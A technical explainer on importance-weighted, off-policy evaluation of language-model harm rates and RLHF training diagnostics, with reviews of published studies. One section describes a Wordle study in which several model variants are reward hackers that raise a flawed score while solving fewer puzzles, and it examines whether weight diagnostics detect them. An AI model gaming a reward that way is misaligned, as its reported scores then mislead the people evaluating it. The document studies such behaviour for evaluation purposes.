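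Best-of-N sampling is an exception where the weights are easy to work with. The target draws N responses from the logging model and returns the highest-scoring one. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* that the weight depends only on where a response's score ranks among the logging model's responses. When there are many possible responses and no tied scores, the weight is close to N · F^(N−1), where F is the fraction of responses with lower scores. The weight can't exceed N however long the response is, and for N = 8 the expected ESS fraction is about 23%.

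### Doubly robust estimates

A doubly robust estimate combines a cheap judge with the expert verdicts in the log. Write g for the cheap judge's score, between 0 and 1. The estimate is

average of g over fresh responses from B + Σ wᵢ(hᵢ − gᵢ) / n

The first part of the doubly robust estimate needs no weights. The second uses the log to correct the cheap judge's mistakes. The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the weights or the cheap judge's scores are right.

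The gain comes from weighting only the judge's errors instead of all the harm. In the 50-response log, suppose the judge agrees with the experts about the heavy response and errs on 20 others with weights near 1. The correction then has a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points. If the judge misses the heavy response, that response alone adds two percentage points, and the standard error is again about 2.0. If the log contained no responses of the heavy kind, the judge's errors on them would go uncorrected, so a judge that misses this kind of harm would make the final estimate too low.

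Xiang and colleagues show the same failure in a simulation with 1,000 labeled outputs and 2,000 unlabeled ones. When the two distributions differed strongly, almost all the weights were close to zero, so the correction nearly vanished and the judge's errors remained. An unweighted correction, known as prediction-powered inference, was also biased because the judge made different errors on the two sets of outputs. Their alternative, which gives more weight to labeled responses similar in meaning to B's responses, had the lowest error in the simulation and needs no token probabilities. However, if a rare harm is unlike anything in the log, the method has no similar labeled responses to weight.

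In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, the doubly robust estimates did no better than a calibrated judge on fresh outputs. Doubly robust estimation is most promising when the models are similar and expert verdicts already exist. Since it needs fresh responses from B anyway, the alternative is to have experts judge some of those responses.

### What fresh sampling costs

For plain sampling from B, a relative standard error of r takes about

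n = (1 − μ) / (μ · r²)

outputs. For a harm rate of 0.2% and a relative standard error of 30%, this is 0.998 / (0.002 × 0.09), or about 5,500. The sample would contain about 11 harmful outputs. To get the same precision from a log, divide by the ESS fraction.

| Source of outputs | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples from B | 5,500 |
| Log with an ESS fraction of 50% | 11,000 |
| Log with an ESS fraction of 5% | 110,000 |
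| Log with an ESS fraction of 0.5% | 1.1 million |

The comparison assumes that weight and outcome are only weakly correlated, as Huang and colleagues require, so B's harmful outputs must have about the same average weight as its harmless ones. Without that assumption, the ordinary estimate needs about H / (μ · r²) logged outputs, where H is the average weight of B's harmful outputs. If H is 200, the estimate needs 1.1 million logged outputs even when the overall ESS fraction is 50%. If the logging model was built to be harmful, H can be far below 1, and the estimate then needs fewer outputs than plain sampling does.

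The table counts outputs, but verdicts are often the main cost. At the price in Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, 5,500 verdicts from GPT-5 would cost about $12. The same number from an expert charging $5 each would cost $27,500. An existing log with 10,000 expert verdicts and an ESS fraction of 50% could save most of that money. A log of the same size with an ESS fraction of 5% would have an ESS of 500 and a relative standard error of about 100%. If the log has no verdicts yet, fresh sampling is cheaper in every row of the table.

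Because the evaluator rarely knows the harm rate in advance, they can sample from B until 12 harmful outputs appear, then divide 11 by one less than the total number of outputs. For rare harms, this gives an unbiased estimate with a relative standard error of about 30%. The evaluator also needs a maximum sample size, n, in case B is almost never harmful. If none of the n outputs is harmful, the evaluator can still report an upper limit of about 3/n on the harm rate.

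### When to refuse a number

An evaluator who can't sample from B should give no point estimate in any of these cases:

- The weights fail the identity test and nobody can rescore the responses.
- The log contains no harmful outputs.
- The harmful ESS is below about 10, which means a relative standard error above 30%.
- K-hat is above its threshold and the tail's share of the weight is not small compared with the harm rate.
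- Nobody has checked the log against outputs from B, and the decision depends on B's harm rate being low.

The cut-off of 10 is a judgement about acceptable precision, and a high-stakes decision may need 100. In the last case, the evaluator can still report an estimate for the kinds of harm seen in A's log, as long as they state that it is not B's total harm rate.

A result can still be useful when its estimate is too unreliable to report. Landesberg and Narayan's calibrated judge overrated the model prompted to mislead users by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with GPT-5's scores. Their procedure omits that model's quality score but still ranks it last, because an error of that size did not change the order. Similarly, when choosing N, Schweisthal and colleagues keep the original model if no option has a lower confidence limit above the original model's reward.

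Weighted estimates can still help with screening, because a high estimate is better evidence than a low one. The ordinary estimate is unbiased and never negative, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 20 times the true harm rate in at most 5% of logs. If the largest acceptable rate is 0.1%, an estimate of 2% or more is a good reason to hold the model back, even when the harmful ESS is very low. The estimate of 2.49% from the 50-response log exceeds this threshold. A low estimate can't clear a model, because a log that lacks the important responses also gives a low estimate. Evaluators can also use high estimates to choose which prompts to test with fresh samples, as Angell and colleagues did with reworded requests.

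### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to see which responses the number depends on and what the log might be missing. The table is an example report for the 50-response log. In this example, the evaluator also drew 1,500 responses from B, judged all of them, and found 37 harmful, including 30 of the heavy kind.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimator | Ordinary, from 10,000 responses by A, one per prompt: 2.49% |
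| Raw diagnostics | Average weight 1.00; ESS 2,016 (20%); k-hat about 0.4 |
| Outcome-specific diagnostics | 50 harmful responses; harmful ESS 1.55; one response contributes 80% of the estimate |
| Coverage check | 30 of B's 1,500 responses have weights above 20, all of them harmful; A's log has one similar response |
| Cap | None; a cap of 100 would give 1.49% |
| Interval | Roughly 0.5% to 11.6%, allowing for reliance on one response |
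| Fresh-sample check | 37 of 1,500 harmful: 2.5%, with a 95% interval of 1.7% to 3.4% |

The evaluator should publish the 2.5% harm rate from the fresh sample. The weighted estimate agrees with it only because this log happened to contain a harmful response with a very large weight. If nobody could run B, the evaluator should report no point estimate, and say that this one response is reason to suspect B's harm rate is well above A's 0.5%.

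## What RLHF training monitors

Reinforcement learning also uses importance weights on language-model outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes responses to a batch of prompts, a second model trained on people's preferences scores them, and a trainer adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. For tasks such as mathematics, a program that checks the answer can replace the preference model. Training libraries log many statistics about the importance weights. Most of these statistics describe single tokens, which limits their use to an evaluator, because a harm estimate depends on whole responses.

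### How training data becomes off-policy

The basic update rule assumes that the current model wrote the responses. When the trainer makes several updates on one batch, this is true only for the first, because each update changes the model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard algorithm designed for reusing batches in this way. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) trained PPO on Atari games with a default of four passes over each batch. More passes made the results worse, although collecting more data offset some of the decline.

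Asynchronous generation widens the gap. Some responses take much longer to generate than others, and a trainer that waits for the slowest leaves hardware idle. Asynchronous systems avoid this by generating responses during training, so a response may come from a version of the model that is many updates old. The numerical mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer, described earlier, adds to the gap.

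In each case the sampler (the engine and model version that generated the response) is the logging model A, and the trainer's current model is the target B. In *Rollout Correction*, the guide to the training library verl, Li (2025) warns that many implementations get A wrong by using the trainer's pre-update probabilities in place of the sampler's. The ratio then leaves out the numerical mismatch between the sampler and the trainer.

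### PPO's clipping and the clip fraction

For each token, PPO computes the ratio r of its probability under the current model to its probability under an earlier reference version. It also uses an advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. PPO maximizes the average of

min(r · advantage, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · advantage)

where the clip function limits r to the given range and ε is often 0.2. If the advantage is positive and r is already above 1.2, raising r further gains nothing, so the token drops out of the update. The same happens if the advantage is negative and r is below 0.8. The clip fraction is the share of tokens affected.

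The clip fraction counts clipped tokens regardless of the size of their ratios, so a clipped token with a ratio of 1.21 counts as much as one with a ratio of 100. A token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 50 doesn't count, because the basic formula doesn't clip it.

The clip fraction also depends on which version of the model is the reference. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents a PPO variant that compares several responses to the same prompt. By default, the trainer makes one update per batch, so the current and reference versions are the same. Every ratio is therefore 1 and the clip fraction is zero, even if the sampler's probabilities differ greatly from the trainer's.

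Li and colleagues tested PPO with a poor choice of reference for clipping. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps while the sampler kept the initial parameters, then measured how far the model ended up from one trained with an up-to-date sampler. One unit was the typical distance between two independent up-to-date runs. When PPO clipped against the trainer's version from before each batch, the model ended 699 units away, compared with 534 without clipping. The clip limited only the trainer's movement within each batch, so its distance from the sampler could keep growing.

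### Approximate KL

Training libraries usually estimate the KL divergence by averaging log A − log B over the sampled tokens. Another estimator averages r − log r − 1, where r is B's probability for the token divided by A's. It has the same expected value and is never negative. Both give a per-token figure, which can look negligible even when the divergence over a whole response is large.

If the KL is 0.001 nats per token and responses have 1,000 tokens, the KL per response is 1 nat. For log-normal weights, the expected ESS fraction is exp(−2 · KL), as derived earlier, which here is exp(−2), or 13.5%.

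| KL per token | Tokens | KL per response | Expected sequence-level ESS fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 82% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 13.5% |
| 0.003 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.25% |
| 0.001 | 4,000 | 4 | 0.03% |

The value of 0.003 comes from the sample output in the documentation of Twinkle, another training library. The token-level statistics for the 13.5% case look excellent. If the tokens' log ratios are independent and normal, their standard deviation is about 0.045, only about one token in 48,000 has a ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2, and the token-level ESS fraction is 99.8%.

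KL also barely reflects behaviour that the sampler rarely shows. In the earlier example, B produces the harm in 0.2% of responses and A in one in a million. If the models otherwise behave alike, the KL estimated from A's outputs would be about 0.002 nats per response, or two millionths of a nat per token for 1,000-token responses. Yet the harmful responses have an importance weight of 2,000, and the true ESS fraction is 20%.

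An evaluator should also check which models the KL compares. In Hugging Face's trainer, it compares the current model with a fixed reference model rather than with the sampler. The trainer logs this KL only when training penalizes moving away from the reference, and that penalty is off by default.

### Truncated, masked and averaged ratios

Many training systems multiply each token's contribution to the update by that token's own ratio, which is usually truncated. Masked importance sampling instead sets the ratio to zero if it falls outside a chosen range. Hugging Face's trainer truncates by default when the vLLM engine generates the responses.

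A token-level ratio corrects for the probability of one token but not for that of the text before it, so token-level weighting is biased for whole responses even without a cap. Multiplying the ratios across the response removes this bias but greatly increases variance, and training systems usually cap the product too. Li's verl guide gives typical caps of 1.5 to 5 for tokens and 2 to 10 for whole sequences.

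A method called GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is the sequence weight raised to the power 1/T for a response of T tokens. This puts responses of different lengths on the same scale, but it hides large weights. If a 1,000-token response has a weight of 1,000, the geometric mean is only 1.007.

M2PO drops tokens from the update until the average squared log ratio (the second moment) of the remaining tokens is below a limit, typically 0.04. That limit is far too loose for importance weights over whole responses. If the log ratios are independent and normal, a variance of 0.04 per token adds up to 40 over 1,000 tokens, which implies an ESS fraction of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The second moment after masking is also a poor measure of the original mismatch, because the remaining tokens satisfy the limit by construction.

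Huang and colleagues tested these methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned grade-school mathematics from responses up to 12 updates old. They tried caps and masks with limits of 2 and 8, applied to token ratios, products and geometric means. Some delayed training collapse, but none reliably prevented it. Capping the product at 8 worked best, and masking the product discarded nearly every response. M2PO's mask sometimes removed almost all tokens. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent collapse either, and it lowered the best accuracy. They deliberately used graphics processors with a large numerical mismatch for this task, so the tests don't separate the effect of old responses from that of numerical errors.

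### ESS as a warning of collapse

In their main diagnostic experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with responses up to ten updates old. They capped the sequence weights at 8 and tracked the sequence-level ESS fraction. The ESS fraction fell first, then the KL between sampler and trainer rose sharply, and reward and validation accuracy dropped steeply. They saw the same pattern in the smaller model on grade-school problems. Their explanation is that once a few responses dominate a batch, the update becomes very noisy and can move the model a long way in a bad direction.

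Their remedy takes smaller steps when the ESS is low:

learning rate = normal learning rate × √(current ESS fraction / on-policy ESS fraction)

The square root comes from a rule of thumb for optimizers such as Adam, that the learning rate can grow with the square root of the batch size. Here the ESS replaces the batch size. If the on-policy fraction is 100% and the current fraction is 4%, the learning rate falls to a fifth of its normal value. The researchers compute the ESS from uncapped weights, although the update still uses capped ones.

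The formula includes the on-policy fraction because it can be below 1 even when the sampler is up to date. The fraction was 1.0 for the mathematics task but 0.55 for a task with tool calls and responses of up to 12,288 tokens. An evaluator who scored such long responses against the model that wrote them might therefore lose almost half the effective sample to scoring differences alone.

The full method also changes the baseline, a value the trainer subtracts from every reward to reduce noise. Responses with large weights and gradients count more towards this baseline. Each of the two changes improved stability and accuracy on its own, and combining them worked best.

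| Task | Oldest responses | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, new method | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 updates | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 updates | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 updates | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

The new method roughly matched synchronous training while using 31% to 60% fewer GPU hours. It also remained stable in a test with responses up to 128 updates old.

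These results support using sequence-level ESS as an early warning of collapse, but they don't show how often ESS falls without one. A high ESS also doesn't guarantee good training. When the researchers instead cut the learning rate to a tenth, ESS stayed at a similar level, but the model learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy.

A later comparison by Li and colleagues was less favourable. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 40 steps with a sampler that kept its initial parameters. Huang and colleagues' method reached 42.6% accuracy, compared with 51.0% for capped token weights and 55.3% for training with an up-to-date sampler. However, they ran each method only once and used plain gradient descent instead of the kind of optimizer the square-root rule is meant for.

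### Numerical discrepancy and policy lag

Li and colleagues split the difference between sampler and trainer into two parts. Write S for the sampler, P₀ for the trainer's program running the sampler's version of the model, and P for the same program running the current version. Then, for each token,

log P − log S = (log P − log P₀) + (log P₀ − log S)

The first bracket is the policy lag caused by updates to the model, and the second is the numerical discrepancy caused by the engine. Separating them takes one extra scoring pass.

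The numerical discrepancy stayed about the same throughout training with an 8-bit sampler, while the policy lag grew by two orders of magnitude with a sampler that kept its initial parameters. Policy lag also biases the next update, which can increase the lag further. Importance weights can interrupt this feedback loop only while the ratios remain fairly even.

To find where capped token weights stop working, the researchers tracked the token-level ESS of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with them. The ESS fraction fell below one half at step 11, compared with step 14 under the normal formula mentioned earlier. The model's results also began to diverge from those of up-to-date training at step 11, and by step 30 they were 152 units apart.

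The researchers then copied the trainer's parameters to the sampler, which they call resynchronization, whenever the token-level ESS fraction fell below one half. They also tested resynchronization in a fuller method that clips the policy lag against the sampler's version and subtracts a term to remove the main bias caused by the numerical discrepancy.

| Method, 1.7-billion-parameter model | Distance at step 40 | Test accuracy |
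|---|---|---|
| Capped weights | 115 | 0.5% |
| Capped weights with resynchronization | 2.6 | 36.6% |
| Full method with resynchronization | 0.6 | 51.9% |
| Up-to-date sampler | 1.0 | 57.6% |

The initial model scored 33.4%. The full method needed only one resynchronization per run, but a training step took 113 seconds, about twice as long as with capped weights. The experiments didn't vary the threshold of one half, and the close match between ESS and the start of the deviation was observed in three runs of one model. One of the three runs with capped weights and resynchronization still collapsed, so even in training, the threshold doesn't guarantee that a run won't collapse.

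KL on the sampler's text did not reveal some of the collapses. Without resynchronization, two of three runs of the full method fell below the initial model's accuracy, yet the KL on text from the old sampler stayed within the range of healthy runs. Sampling from the trained models revealed the problem. In the collapsed models, about 90% of the KL from the initial model came from tokens to which the initial model gave a probability below 0.001. Before the collapses, this share was at most 14%. The trained models had moved to text that the old sampler almost never produced, just as a target model can produce a kind of harm that is missing from the log.

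### What training libraries log

The libraries differ in how many weight diagnostics they report. RLinf's *Training Metrics* defines approximate KL and the clip fraction, and Twinkle also reports the largest KL for a single token. Swift's *training inference mismatch* includes the ESS, the average weight, the fraction of samples truncated or masked, KL and chi-square. Swift can log such diagnostics without changing the training updates. Hugging Face's list of logged metrics has clip fractions but no ESS.

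ByteDance's *Rollout Correction Helper Module* (2025), the source code for verl's diagnostics, has the fullest set. It computes the ESS, several summaries of the weights, KL, perplexity, and chi-square at both token and sequence level. It doesn't compute k-hat, and Hugging Face's list includes neither ESS nor k-hat. An evaluator who wants k-hat would need to save the uncapped log weight of every response and compute it separately.

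The ESS in verl needs careful interpretation because the code computes it after truncating the weights. Li's guide includes an example health check with five warnings. The table shows the results of this check for the earlier case of 1,000-token responses with a KL of 0.001 per token, using sequence-level weights and the default cap of 2.

| Statistic | Expected value | The example warns if |
|---|---|---|
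| Average capped weight | 0.65 | below 0.5 or above 2 |
| ESS fraction of capped weights | 49% | below 30% |
| Standard deviation of capped weights | 0.65 | above 1 |
| KL per token | 0.001 | above 0.1 in size |
| Token-level chi-square | 0.002 | above 1 |

All five checks pass, although the ESS fraction of the uncapped weights is 13.5%. The KL limit is especially loose for long responses. At 0.1 nats per token, even a ten-token response would have an expected ESS fraction of 13.5%.

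The most useful figure in verl's logs is the sequence-level chi-square, which the health check doesn't test. verl computes it from the weights before truncation, limiting them only to prevent numerical overflow. Here its expected value is 6.4, and 1/(1 + 6.4) gives the correct ESS fraction of 13.5%. This conversion works only when the average weight is close to 1, because the code subtracts 1 from the average squared weight without first dividing by the square of the average weight. If every weight in a batch were one half, the reported chi-square would be −0.75 and the formula would give an impossible ESS fraction of 400%.

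Some metric names can also mislead. When verl uses token-level weights, its "sequence" statistics summarize the average token weight in each response. They don't include the product of the ratios, which is the weight an evaluator needs.

### Why a healthy training run doesn't validate a harm estimate

RLHF training can tolerate some bias. Capping a weight slightly distorts an update but can prevent one response from ruining it. The next step brings a new batch, and engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint if validation scores fall. An evaluator has to defend a single estimate that no later batch will correct. In training, the sampler may be a few updates behind the trainer. The two models are often much further apart in an evaluation, where the target may be a different model altogether.

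A small change in token probabilities can produce a large change in harm. Suppose every response has 1,000 tokens and the first token decides whether the model complies with a harmful request or refuses. Model A complies 0.1% of the time and model B 10% of the time, and they give the same probabilities to all later tokens. B's harm rate is therefore a hundred times A's.

The first token of a harmful response has a ratio of 100, and the first token of a refusal has a ratio of 0.90. All other ratios are 1. In A's log, one token in a million is outside PPO's usual range, and the KL is 0.0001 nats per token. The token-level ESS fraction is 99%, but the sequence-level ESS fraction is only 9%. Capping the token ratios at 2 raises the token-level fraction to 100% after rounding.

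The weights used in training would also give the wrong answer. The table shows the average of the ordinary estimate for each choice of weight.

| Weight | Value for a harmful response | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Product of token ratios | 100 | 10% |
| Product, capped at 2 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Average token ratio | 1.10 | 0.11% |
| Geometric mean of token ratios | 1.005 | 0.10% |
| Product, masked above 2 | 0 | 0% |

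Only the full product is correct on average, and it is still noisy. A log of 10,000 responses would contain about ten harmful ones, giving a relative standard error of about 32%. An evaluator who reused a training library's capped weights would probably report that B was almost as safe as A.

Some training practices carry over to evaluation. Huang and colleagues compute the ESS from uncapped sequence weights, as evaluators should. The split by Li and colleagues is also useful, because the identity test measures its numerical part. Sampling from the current model exposed the collapses that KL missed, and evaluators take the same precaution when they check a log against responses from the target.

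When an evaluator uses one log to assess a series of new checkpoints, the log becomes less informative as the checkpoints move away from the logging model. Eventually the evaluator needs a new log from a more recent model, which is the counterpart of resynchronization in training. The training cut-off of one half for token-level ESS is not a suitable threshold for replacing the log, because with independent token ratios it would imply a sequence-level ESS fraction of about 10⁻³⁰ for a response of only 100 tokens. The evaluator should replace the log when the harmful ESS becomes too low for the required standard error, or when samples from the new checkpoint contain harm that the log lacks.

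## What published off-policy evaluations of language models report

A diagnostic such as the ESS is useful only if it predicts how wrong an estimate is. Researchers can test this by making an estimate from a log, then running the target model and comparing the results. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) describes such a test on eight small models that play a word game, and Schweisthal and colleagues ran one for best-of-N sampling on mathematics problems. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation*, Pei, Bo and colleagues evaluated a treatment-recommending model that nobody could safely try on patients. The table compares these studies with the work of Bhargava and colleagues, Landesberg and Narayan, and Angell and colleagues.

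| Study | Quantity estimated | Weight diagnostics reported | Check against the target | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhargava and colleagues (2024) | How often a model's first choice is the one people prefer | None | Known values for stored responses | Weight sets of responses, not ordered lists |
| Landesberg and Narayan (2025) | Response quality | ESS, tail index, coverage | Fresh outputs scored by GPT-5 | Use a calibrated judge on fresh outputs |
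| Angell and colleagues (2026) | Harm rate per request | None | 10,000 direct samples per request | 500 to 1,000 weighted samples can replace 10,000 direct ones |
| Wordle study (2026) | Average game score | ESS, largest weight and others | Fresh games | Use weights for screening, then test directly |
| Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) | Accuracy of best-of-N | ESS, share of non-zero weights | 512 stored responses per problem | Combine weights with a reward model |
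| Pei and colleagues (2026) | Discounted survival | ESS, largest weight, share of capped ratios | None | A prospective study must come before clinical use |

### An ESS cut-off of 5% in the Wordle study

In Wordle, a player has six attempts to guess a hidden word and learns after each guess which letters are right. The Wordle study used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, and allowed only 156 words, so its author could compute the exact probability of every guess. The logging model played 2,000 games, choosing a random word 15% of the time so that any allowed word could be guessed. From this log, the author estimated the average score of each of eight variants of the model, then had each variant play to measure its real average. The author decided in advance to trust only estimates with an ESS fraction above 5%.

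Three of the variants were reward hackers, which raised their score while getting worse at the real task. The score gave more credit for a right letter in the wrong place than for one in the right place, so a model could score well by collecting misplaced letters instead of solving the puzzle. The author measured real performance separately, by how quickly each variant solved its puzzles.

| Target | ESS fraction | Ordinary estimate | Self-normalized estimate | Measured score | Error of self-normalized estimate |
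|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly changed | 64% | 0.395–0.413 | 0.397–0.413 | 0.385–0.401 | about 0.01 |
| Trained on the flawed score, not a hacker | 48% | 0.398 | 0.396 | 0.382 | 0.014 |
| Worse player | 12% | 0.358 | 0.365 | 0.355 | 0.010 |
| Better player | 3% | 0.444 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.000 |
| Mild hacker | below 0.5% | 0.415 | 0.321 | 0.443 | −0.122 |
| Higher score, unchanged performance | below 0.5% | 0.113 | 0.504 | 0.563 | −0.059 |
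| Hacker that solves more puzzles | below 0.5% | 0.194 | 0.507 | 0.524 | −0.017 |
| Strong hacker | below 0.5% | 0.250 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.000 |

No bad self-normalized estimate passed the 5% cut-off, but this is weak evidence that the cut-off works, because only three estimates passed. Even if 63% of the estimates above a cut-off were bad, three estimates would all be good about once in 20 tries. The results also don't show that 5% is better than other values. No target had an ESS fraction between 3% and 12%, so any cut-off in that range would have passed the same three estimates. A cut-off of 1% would have passed one more, which was correct to three decimal places.

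A high ESS also did not rule out a biased formula. Another version of the self-normalized estimate, which normalizes the weights separately at each turn, gave 0.48 to 0.51 for the slightly changed variant. This was about 0.1 too high, even though the ESS fraction was 64%. Games that end early drop out of the later turns, so the averages for those turns cover only the longer games.

### Whether the accurate low-ESS estimates were luck

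The better player's ESS fraction of 3% gives an effective sample of about 60 games. The study doesn't report how much scores vary from game to game, but if their standard deviation is 0.15, an average over 60 games has a standard error of about 0.02. A fairly accurate estimate was therefore likely, although exact agreement was luck.

For the last four targets, the ESS was below 10 games, so under the same assumption the standard error was at least 0.05. An estimate with a standard error of 0.05 falls within 0.02 of the truth about 30% of the time. Two of the four estimates were that close and the other two missed by 0.06 and 0.12, roughly what chance would produce.

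The weights still carried some information, since four of the five low-ESS estimates moved from the logging model's own score of about 0.40 towards the target's true score. A self-normalized estimate is mostly an average over the logged games that resemble the target's play, so a few such games are enough if nearly all of them score around 0.5. A few outputs are not enough to estimate a harm rate, because harmful outputs can be rare. For example, if 1% of outputs are harmful, a sample of ten will contain no harm about 90% of the time.

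The ordinary estimates show more clearly that the log was inadequate. For three of the last four targets, they were less than half the measured score. The ordinary and self-normalized estimates differed by less than 0.02 above the cut-off and by 0.05 to 0.39 below it. An evaluator can compare the two estimates without running the target.

The published figures also reveal that much of the weight was missing. For the variant with unchanged performance, the largest weight was 15.3 and the ESS was below 10. The sum of squared weights is at most the largest weight times the sum of the weights, so

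ESS ≥ (sum of weights) / (largest weight)

The weights summed to less than 153, so their average over 2,000 games was below 0.08 instead of 1. The mean-weight test would have flagged this estimate. For the mild hacker, which had the worst estimate, a single game had a weight of 2,041, more than the expected total for the entire log.

### Why low ESS did not identify reward hacking

ESS falls as a model moves away from the logging model, whether the change is good or bad, so it can't be used to detect reward hacking. In the first results, all three hackers had an ESS fraction near zero, and the slightly changed variant had 64%. Two more variants also had low fractions. One had trained further on examples of good play, and its ESS fraction was 3% even though its real performance was about twice the logging model's. The other had become worse at both the score and the game, and its ESS fraction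 was 12%.

Even an accurate estimate would not have exposed the hackers, because it measured the flawed score. The estimate for the strong hacker, 0.525, was correct and well above the logging model's 0.396, but the hacker solved only 12.5% of its puzzles, compared with 58% for the logging model. An evaluator would also have to estimate real performance, using the same unreliable weights.

The author then compared a hacker with a harmless variant whose weights had about the same variance, splitting the log into 20 parts and computing six statistics on each. ESS and the entropy of the weights each distinguished the two models perfectly. But the author also required a statistic to track the gap between the score and real performance more closely than it tracked the variance of the weights, and none of the six met this requirement. ESS came closest, with an absolute correlation of 0.44 when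 the rule required 0.50. The author acknowledges that the test is doubtful because the hacker's gap came from weights with an ESS near zero.

The perfect separation probably reflects missing weight rather than hacking. By the earlier formula, the ESS fraction depends only on the mean and variance of the weights. This hacker's largest weight was 64, so its average weight was below 0.32 by the calculation above. Any target that mostly plays games missing from the log would have the same low ESS, whether or not it hacked.

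The author also counted how often each variant chose words that the logging model would pick almost only through random exploration, a statistic that looked more promising. The share was 1% to 5% for the harmless variants, 12% for the worse player, and 15% or 16% for the hackers. But it was also 12% for the variant with unchanged performance. The author treats the pattern as a way to decide which models to test first, and did not test a hacker that uses familiar words.

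The direct tests also gave a misleading result at first. The variant whose performance had not changed was mistaken for a hacker because its real performance seemed to have fallen by 0.051. The author then found that the models had played different puzzles. Two retrained copies, tested on the same puzzles as the original model, showed changes of −0.002 and +0.002.

### Best-of-N: a low ESS with mostly reliable intervals

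Schweisthal and colleagues tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with three language models and two reward models. They stored 512 responses to each of 3,973 problems and checked whether each response was correct. To estimate the accuracy of best-of-N, they picked one random response per problem and used only those 3,973 results. They used the other responses, without their results, to rank the chosen one. The two estimates that use predicted rewards also included the predictions for these other responses in the average. The researchers repeated this 500 times and compared the estimates with the accuracy calculated from all the stored responses.

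The ESS fell from 3,973 at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256, which is close to what theory predicts. With exact ranks, the average squared weight is N²/(2N − 1), or 128 at N = 256, so the expected ESS is 31. Ranking each response against only 511 others makes the weights noisier and lowers the expected ESS to about 23. At N = 512, the ESS was about 10, and only 0.5% of the problems had nonzero weight.

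The next table shows the range of results across the six model pairs at N = 256. Errors and widths are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Estimate | Typical error | Width of 95% interval | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 16 to 20 | 63 to 74 | 92% to 95% |
| Doubly robust | 4 to 10 | 13 to 36 | 75% to 90% |
| Reward predictions only | 1 to 10 | below 1 | 0% |

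Here the ESS predicted the error of the weighted estimate well. If correct and incorrect answers have similar weights, an ordinary estimate of accuracy μ has a standard error of about √(μ/ESS), which is about 18 percentage points at an accuracy of 80% and an ESS of 25. The researchers didn't test a self-normalized estimate, which would have a standard error of about 8 points by the usual formula. Self-normalization helps much more here than it would for a rare harm because correct answers are common.

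Estimates based on reward predictions alone had the smallest typical error in all six cases, but their intervals never contained the true value. The intervals account for sampling noise but not for systematic errors in the predictions, so an evaluator with only the log could not have known whether an estimate was off by 1 point or 10.

The doubly robust intervals were narrower than the weighted ones but too often excluded the true value, and this affected the choice of N. For Qwen3.5-4B with the weaker reward model, every N above 1 lowered accuracy. Choosing the N with the highest doubly robust estimate gave a worse result than N = 1 in 73% of repetitions. Requiring the lower confidence limit to exceed the original model's accuracy reduced this to 14%. With the wider weighted intervals, the same rule led to a harmful choice in only 1% of repetitions.

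### Sepsis treatment: an ESS of two patients out of 500

Pei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate clinicians treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the model assigns probabilities to 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. The full system draws eight suggestions from Qwen3-4B, and a separate numerical model picks the one with the best predicted outcome. The researchers tested the system on the records of 500 patients, with about ten decisions per patient.

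The system had an ESS of 1.9, and one patient carried 67% of the total weight. The untrained Qwen3-4B did little better, with an ESS of 2.1. The problem is not specific to language models. A small numerical network trained to imitate the same clinicians had an ESS of only 2.5, although the cap of 20 affected just 0.2% of its ratios. Nobody knew the clinicians' true probabilities, so the researchers estimated them with another network of the same design. The imitation network also used a temperature of 0.7, which made its choices more predictable. Over ten decisions, modest differences like these were enough to concentrate most of the weight on a few patients.

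The researchers therefore relied partly on fitted Q evaluation. This method trains a model to predict the final outcome of each treatment, assuming that all later decisions follow the target policy. Averaging the predictions over the patients' first recorded states gives an estimate that needs no importance weights. But their main estimate was doubly robust, so it still used capped weights to correct those predictions.

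| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| Full language-model system | 0.881 | 0.685 |
| Random treatment | −1.498 | 0.395 |

The scale runs from −1 for death to 1 for survival, with later outcomes discounted slightly. The doubly robust estimates put the system 0.214 above the clinicians, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300. Pei and colleagues consider agreement between the two methods more informative than either alone, because the methods fail in different ways. However, both methods use the same fitted predictions, and the weights that correct those predictions have an ESS of about two patients. The doubly robust estimate for random treatment is below −1, the worst possible outcome.

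The clinicians' results allow a rough check of the fitted predictions. Every weight for the clinicians is 1, so their doubly robust estimate is close to the average outcome in the records. The fitted Q evaluation estimate for the clinicians is 0.10 lower, an error almost as large as the 0.118 improvement the method predicts for the new system.

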